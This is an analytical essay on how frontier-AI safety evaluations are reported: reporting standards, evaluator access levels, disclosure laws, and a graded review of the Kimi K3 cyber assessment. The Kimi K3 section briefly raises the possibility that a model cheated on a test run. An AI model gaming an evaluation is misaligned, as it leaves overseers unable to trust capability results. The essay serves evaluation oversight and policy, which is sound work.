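The longer account specifies which exact model the testers used, when they used it and which safeguards were on. It lists the tools the model had, the number of attempts it got and the size of its computing budget. It also describes what elicitation the testers tried, how well people do on the same tasks, how uncertain the result is, and how the testers got from the result to their conclusion.

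Leaving out a human baseline can change how readers interpret a score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind compared its scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better than its predecessors but not whether that was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and roughly level on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests, which makes Gemini look better than it should.

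The format of a test can matter as much. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one right answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the version it recommends, in which a model must select every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, but did not explain that the easier questions might not show a difference between the two models.

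### Two reporting standards

Testers can use an existing list of what to report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to produce *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge. It includes 28 criteria and a three-page template. STREAM does not yet cover uplift trials or red-teaming, but most of it would apply equally well to a set of hacking tasks.

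The other list is VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor drew up after finding how far academic papers lag behind the best models. It is for researchers who test an existing model on a practical task. Three of the items form a minimum: the exact model version, whether its reasoning mode was on, and the "capability frame", which is whether the paper makes claims about the best models available, the ones people commonly use, or one particular tier. A paper that tested a small, cheap model would fail the third item if it claimed to describe the best models. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that reporting the minimum would take about two sentences, and they propose that journals reject papers that leave it out.

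The table compares the summary checklists of the two standards.

| What the reader needs | VERSIO-AI | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Yes | Yes |
| Test dates | Yes | No |
| Safeguards active in the test | No | Yes |
| Tools and scaffold | Yes, as two items | Only as part of elicitation |
| Number of attempts | Yes | Yes |
| Computing budget | Reasoning effort only | Only as part of elicitation |
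| Elicitation tried | Prompting strategy | Yes |
| Human baseline | Any comparison will do | Yes, or a reason for its absence |
| Uncertainty | Number of runs only | Yes |
| Reasoning from result to conclusion | The conclusion must match the evidence | Yes, including what would prove it wrong |

STREAM is the better starting point for a risk assessment because it covers which safeguards were on, and a reader cannot interpret a low score without knowing that. It also covers things only a developer's staff would know, such as how long they had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed. But an assessor should add the test dates from VERSIO-AI. VERSIO-AI is inconsistent about how important the dates are, since a missing date is not a reason to reject a submission in the paper but is one of only two reasons in the separate specification. For a risk assessment the date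 is essential, because the conclusion may hold for only a few months. Neither checklist has an item for the cost of an attempt, which a reader needs to work out how many attempts a gang could afford.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to measure the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy every criterion and still have run a poor test. A developer that gave Larch one short attempt and described it perfectly would get full marks, though readers could at least see that the test was poor.

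### What developers disclose in practice

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, compared what eight companies had published about their elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had described some of it. The institute marked Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud "Not Mentioned". Those five may have done elicitation work without reporting it, but a reader of their reports cannot tell whether a poor result is due to the model's limits or to inadequate testing.

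The three companies that described their methods did so unevenly. Google DeepMind gave the number of attempts for its hacking tests, between 10 and 50. Anthropic reported that its tests on biological and other weapons used versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that would not refuse. OpenAI listed custom training, scaffolds and prompting among its methods for GPT-5, but did not say which it used in each evaluation. A reader can't tell whether a particular low score came from a model that was refusing.

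Reed and colleagues examined three reports from spring 2025 more closely, all among the most detailed of the time. Two analysts usually scored each test against STREAM separately, then settled their differences in a meeting and sent the results to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria they tallied, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. None of the reports met the other seven, which included full details of the elicitation, a sample question, and a statement of what result would have disproved the conclusion.

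Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology scores but no human scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. On their best-reported tests, OpenAI and Anthropic each at least partly met about half the criteria that applied, and Google DeepMind met about a quarter on the same basis. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have followed it, and the reports are now old.

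A newer comparison suggests that the divide between companies has lasted. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The index credits Anthropic with strong elicitation and OpenAI with a wide range of outside testing.

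These grades are a rough guide. Each one covers six indicators, including bug bounties and uplift trials, and the experts chose their own weights, so an F in risk assessment does not reflect elicitation alone. The Chinese companies also work under different rules. The institute notes that no binding national standard in China explicitly addresses risks from frontier models, although a draft standard in Shanghai would have evaluators document their methods and analyse their false negatives and false positives.

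Reports describe what a company did for one model, while safety frameworks set out what it promises to do for all its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

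An industry this young was bound to score badly against nuclear power, and Stelling and colleagues graded documents, which may promise more or less than the companies do. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative. The widest gap was in governance, where the median score was 20% but a company that copied its best peers would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. As far as outsiders can tell, many of these companies have nobody assigned to check the assessment before it is sent outside the company.

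Companies also revise their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. Without a log of the changes and the reasons for them, readers can't tell whether a company made a sensible correction or backed away from a commitment.

### How much access evaluators get

Even a complete report leaves readers relying on the developer's own account. An outside evaluator can test that account if the developer allows enough access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into use of the model, information about it, and time. Evaluators often get little of all three. For example, Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

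The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they match to phrases in the code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Matching phrase in the code | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update or a low-risk model |
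| AL2 | Also see some of the model's internal workings | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | See all of the internal workings and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

With AL1 access, evaluators can still learn a lot from prompts alone if the developer switches off the filters and supplies a version of the model that does not refuse. If they can also read the model's written reasoning, they can often tell a refusal from a lack of skill. But *The Elicitation Game* showed that prompts can miss capabilities that fine-tuning would bring out, so finding nothing at this level is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability.

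At AL2, evaluators might see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose Larch answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, and picks the right answer 30% of the time. An evaluator who asks ten times could easily get one right answer or five. With the probabilities, the evaluator can read off the 30% from a single query, which saves a lot of time when the evaluator has only a week.

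Under the proposal, the developer should give deeper access when a model's abilities have jumped, but evaluators may need deeper access to discover the jump. A developer could start every new model at AL1 and agree in advance to move up a level if the model comes within a set distance of a capability threshold. The timetable would then have to include the extra weeks, and most developers would probably object to that. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluations with anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days.

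Developers have reasonable worries about giving evaluators access to their models. A model's output probabilities are useful to an evaluator, but they can also help someone work out the model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator given a version that never refuses requests could use it for an attack or have it stolen. A firm that tests models for several companies may unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. The developer's staff also have to manage the access in the weeks before a release, when they are busiest.

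Charnock and colleagues respond by proposing practices from other industries. A developer can let evaluators take specific measurements through an interface without handing over the weights. It can give them temporary accounts, log what they do, have them sign confidentiality agreements, and keep the most sensitive documents in a room on its own premises. One member of staff can act as their contact, and standard terms would remove the need to negotiate each evaluation from scratch. Some of the more protective technology is still awkward to use. Secure enclaves, for example, which are sealed computing environments for analysing sensitive data, require everyone involved to be online at once.

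These answers seem good enough for AL2. They are less convincing for fine-tuning a very capable model, where a single leak could do more damage than a missed finding. For that level of access, a government institute with secure premises is a better choice than a small contractor. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already commission outside assessments that no law requires. But companies chose the terms of those assessments, so their willingness is weak evidence that they would accept deeper ones.

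### Choosing evaluators who can disagree

Even when evaluators have full access, the published findings can mislead if the developer decides which ones to publish. Suppose Larch has a dangerous ability, and each evaluator has an independent 50% chance of missing it. A developer that hires one evaluator and publishes the result will publish a false reassurance half the time. If it hires three and publishes only the most favourable result, it will publish a false reassurance 87.5% of the time, even though all three were honest. A report should therefore list every outside evaluation the developer commissioned, including any that it stopped early.

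McCaslin and colleagues draw a comparison with Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. No published evidence suggests that an AI company has done the same with a dangerous-capability evaluation. But an evaluator whose next contract depends on the company has some reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks. Readers can judge this if the report discloses who paid, who could delay or edit publication, how long the evaluators had, and what they asked for but did not get.

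Under Appendix 3.5 of the EU's code, signatories agree to have their models tested by qualified, independent evaluators as well as by their own staff. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, and proper information security. A signatory can go without them if its model is at least as safe as one already fully assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty. Few organisations have both the biology expertise and the security for the hardest tests, so signatories may use the second exemption often. Because that exemption depends on an early search, an assessor who reads that a company found no suitable evaluator should ask when it started looking.

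### Details too dangerous to publish

Some of the evidence that outsiders want to see would also help attackers. If a new scaffold raised Larch's score from four hacking tasks to twelve, the developer could publish the code to prove how hard it had tried to draw out the model's abilities, but criminals could then download it too.

Most of the ten answers carry no such risk. An attacker gains nothing from the test dates, the number of attempts or the confidence interval. The risk comes mainly from publishing the content of the tests and the details of the elicitation, but even then a developer can usually describe the effort without revealing the method. It could report that two engineers spent six weeks on the scaffold, that the model then solved eight more tasks, and that a second rebuild added none. Attackers would still learn that a better scaffold is possible, but they probably assume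 that already.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as AISI, and print a statement from that body. Reed and colleagues counted a criterion as met when they found such a statement. The statement's value depends on what the outside body is willing to endorse. Readers can rely more on "AISI read all the questions and agrees that they cover the steps in our threat model" than on "AISI reviewed our methods", which could mean an afternoon's reading.

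Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 includes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or make a plan, and how dangerous a high score would be depends heavily on which it was. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question, with parts removed if necessary. Developers also keep questions private so that later models don't learn the answers in training, but publishing one would spoil at most one of the 33.

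Governments also keep parts of their assessments secret. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities. A month later, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had a framework for evaluating frontier models and was not releasing it. The government has good reasons to hide classified hacking tests, but it is harder to see why it needs to hide the whole framework, including how many attempts a model gets or who reviews the result. If officials clear a model for release under a secret framework, the public doesn't learn what results would have worried them.

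### What the law requires

The EU's code contains the most detailed duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Appendix 3.1, signatories agree to use testing that is at least state of the art, includes open-ended tests, and meets three scientific standards. Internal validity means that the test measured what the testers think it did, so that a broken program did not cause the failures. External validity means that the result carries over to real use. Reproducibility means that another team would get much the same result by following the same steps. Under Appendix 3.2, signatories also agree to use elicitation that is strong enough to avoid understating the model's capabilities and is matched to the people who might misuse it. A signatory that reports only that "the model failed our hacking tests" has not shown that it met any of these requirements.

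The provider sends its model report to the AI Office, which can use the powers it gained in August 2026 to compare the report with the testers' own records. Readers of a system card cannot make that comparison. The office has a small staff and will probably examine only a few reports closely. Because providers do not know which ones, they all have some reason to be careful.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The Future of Life Institute lists matching clauses in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

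The California law's clause on summaries doesn't mention token limits, human baselines or elicitation, so a developer could probably comply with a very short summary that would fail most of STREAM's criteria. The law also lets developers remove trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety or cybersecurity, though they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why.

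The penalties differ greatly. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover and is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

California's approach may also give developers a reason to be vague. A developer can be in breach if it does not follow its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as failing to follow it. They found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. A breach would be hard to show if a company had promised to retest "as appropriate" rather than every three months. Lawmakers could fix this by setting minimum content for the framework and the report, and the ten questions would be a reasonable start.

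Reporting an assessment takes little extra time, because the testers already know the model version, the dates and the token limit, and the STREAM template is three pages long. So developers have a weak case when they object that they lack time to report before a release. Human baselines, outside evaluators and repeated runs cost money that a small company may struggle to find, but that is the cost of testing properly rather than of reporting. A developer that cannot afford a human baseline can write that it has none, which lets readers discount the score.

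The objection about secrecy is stronger, because a competitor could learn something from a full account of how a developer elicited its model's best performance. But the objection applies to only a small part of the report, which the developer can give to the AI Office or AISI in confidence, so it does not explain why five companies published nothing about elicitation.

### Reading the assessment of Kimi K3

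Governments that test models should meet the same standard. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to publish as open weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes posted their findings on 23 July and updated them on 12 August.

The institutes found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models and ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model most capable of hacking. On ExploitBench, the test of attacks on 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice in the browser, which the best models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.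 It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

In the table, "met" means the assessment answers the question, "unmet" means it shows that the testers did not do what the question asks for, and "not stated" means a reader cannot tell whether they did.

| Question | Mark | What the assessment contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which exact model? | Not stated | The name and release date, but no version identifier and no description of how the testers reached the model |
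| 2. When did the tests run? | Not stated | Only the dates of publication and update |
| 3. Which safeguards were on? | Met | The testers turned off the American models' safeguards; Kimi K3's own did not stop it from attempting attacks |
| 4. Which tools and scaffold? | Not stated | Nothing |
| 5. How many attempts? | Met | Ten on the network; 41 samples for the 41 browser flaws |
| 6. What computing budget? | Met for the network, not stated for ExploitBench | 100 million tokens per attempt on the network |
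| 7. What elicitation did the testers try? | Not stated | No account of prompts, alternative scaffolds or further training for Kimi K3 |
| 8. Did people attempt the same tasks? | Unmet | An estimate that an expert would need about 20 hours for the network attack, and no human scores |
| 9. How uncertain is the result? | Met | 95% confidence intervals for ExploitBench, and a warning that the overall score rests on that one test |
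| 10. How does the conclusion follow? | Met | A limited claim, with the differences between the simulated network and real ones |

The answer to the last question is a good example of how to report a finding. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it a way into the network. They list the ways the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, including a deliberately planted route. They also call the results preliminary and explain that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

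One genuine success is enough to show that Kimi K3 can complete such an attack, so the gaps in the table hardly affect that claim. It does depend on the model not having cheated on that run, and the institutes do not mention checking this. Even at a success rate of one in ten, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. With only ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

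The claim that Kimi K3 is far behind the leaders depends much more on the missing answers. If the testers used a scaffold that suited the American models better, part of the gap came from the scaffold. The same month, AISI tested other open-weight models on the same simulated network with the same token limit, and acknowledged that its set-up probably underestimated them slightly. The joint assessment has no such warning. Its first version also came out before the planned release of the weights, and it does not mention any attempt to retrain the model, as an attacker could do once the weights were public. The gap on ExploitBench is large enough that better elicitation would probably not have closed it, but a reader cannot tell how much it might have narrowed.

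So a hospital could reasonably have used the assessment in July as a reason to fix its basic defences, but the assessment would have been a less reliable basis for a government to judge how long it had before open models caught up. On 24 October Moonshot introduced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The new model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Moonshot's statement may have been true, since the model might have been even better at hacking without the reduction, but it did not show how much ability was left.

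A human baseline for the network attack would have taken real effort. Five experts working 20 hours each at $150 an hour would have cost $15,000, and the institutes had a week between the model's release and their first publication. The testers could have filled the other gaps in a paragraph, since they must have known which version they used, on which days, with what tools and under what token limit.
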